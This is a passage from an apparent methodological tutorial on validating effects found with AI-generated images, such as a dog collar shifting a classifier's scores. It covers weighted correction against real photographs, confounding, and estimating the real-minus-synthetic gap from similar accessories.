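With w = 1, this gives 0.15 + (0.20 − 0.23) = 0.12, as before. With w = 0.5 it gives 0.135, and with w = 0 it leaves the 0.15 from the photographs unchanged. If the correlation is weak, the best weight is close to zero, so in a reasonably large sample the method should do at least about as well as using the photographs alone.

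None of these calculations removes confounding from the photographs. If the collared dogs are also better groomed, and the grooming raises their scores by 0.05, the corrected effect of 0.12 includes that 0.05. The interval doesn't reflect this error because it covers only variation between samples.

### When no photographs exist

Wiles and colleagues consider it an advantage that generated images aren't limited to what exists on the web. This helps in a search for rare errors, but nobody can check the result on photographs if the scene has never been photographed.

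The experimenter can often still make real pictures, either by photographing a dog in an unusual collar or by cutting a collar out of one photograph and pasting it onto another. Pasting leaves visible edges, so the comparison picture should have a patch of plain fur pasted in the same place. Neither method involves a generator, so a similar effect in these pictures would be good evidence that the generator didn't cause the original effect.

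If that is impossible too, the experimenter can measure the real-minus-synthetic gap for similar concepts that people do photograph. Suppose the gaps for five other dog accessories are −0.08, −0.02, −0.11, 0.01 and −0.05, with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.047. Adding the average gap to a synthetic effect of 0.20 for the new accessory gives 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.30. The interval is wide because it is based on only five accessories, and it is valid only if the new accessory is no more unusual than the others.

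Without such a comparison, the finding supports only a claim about generated images, and the experimenter should report it with the generator's name and version.
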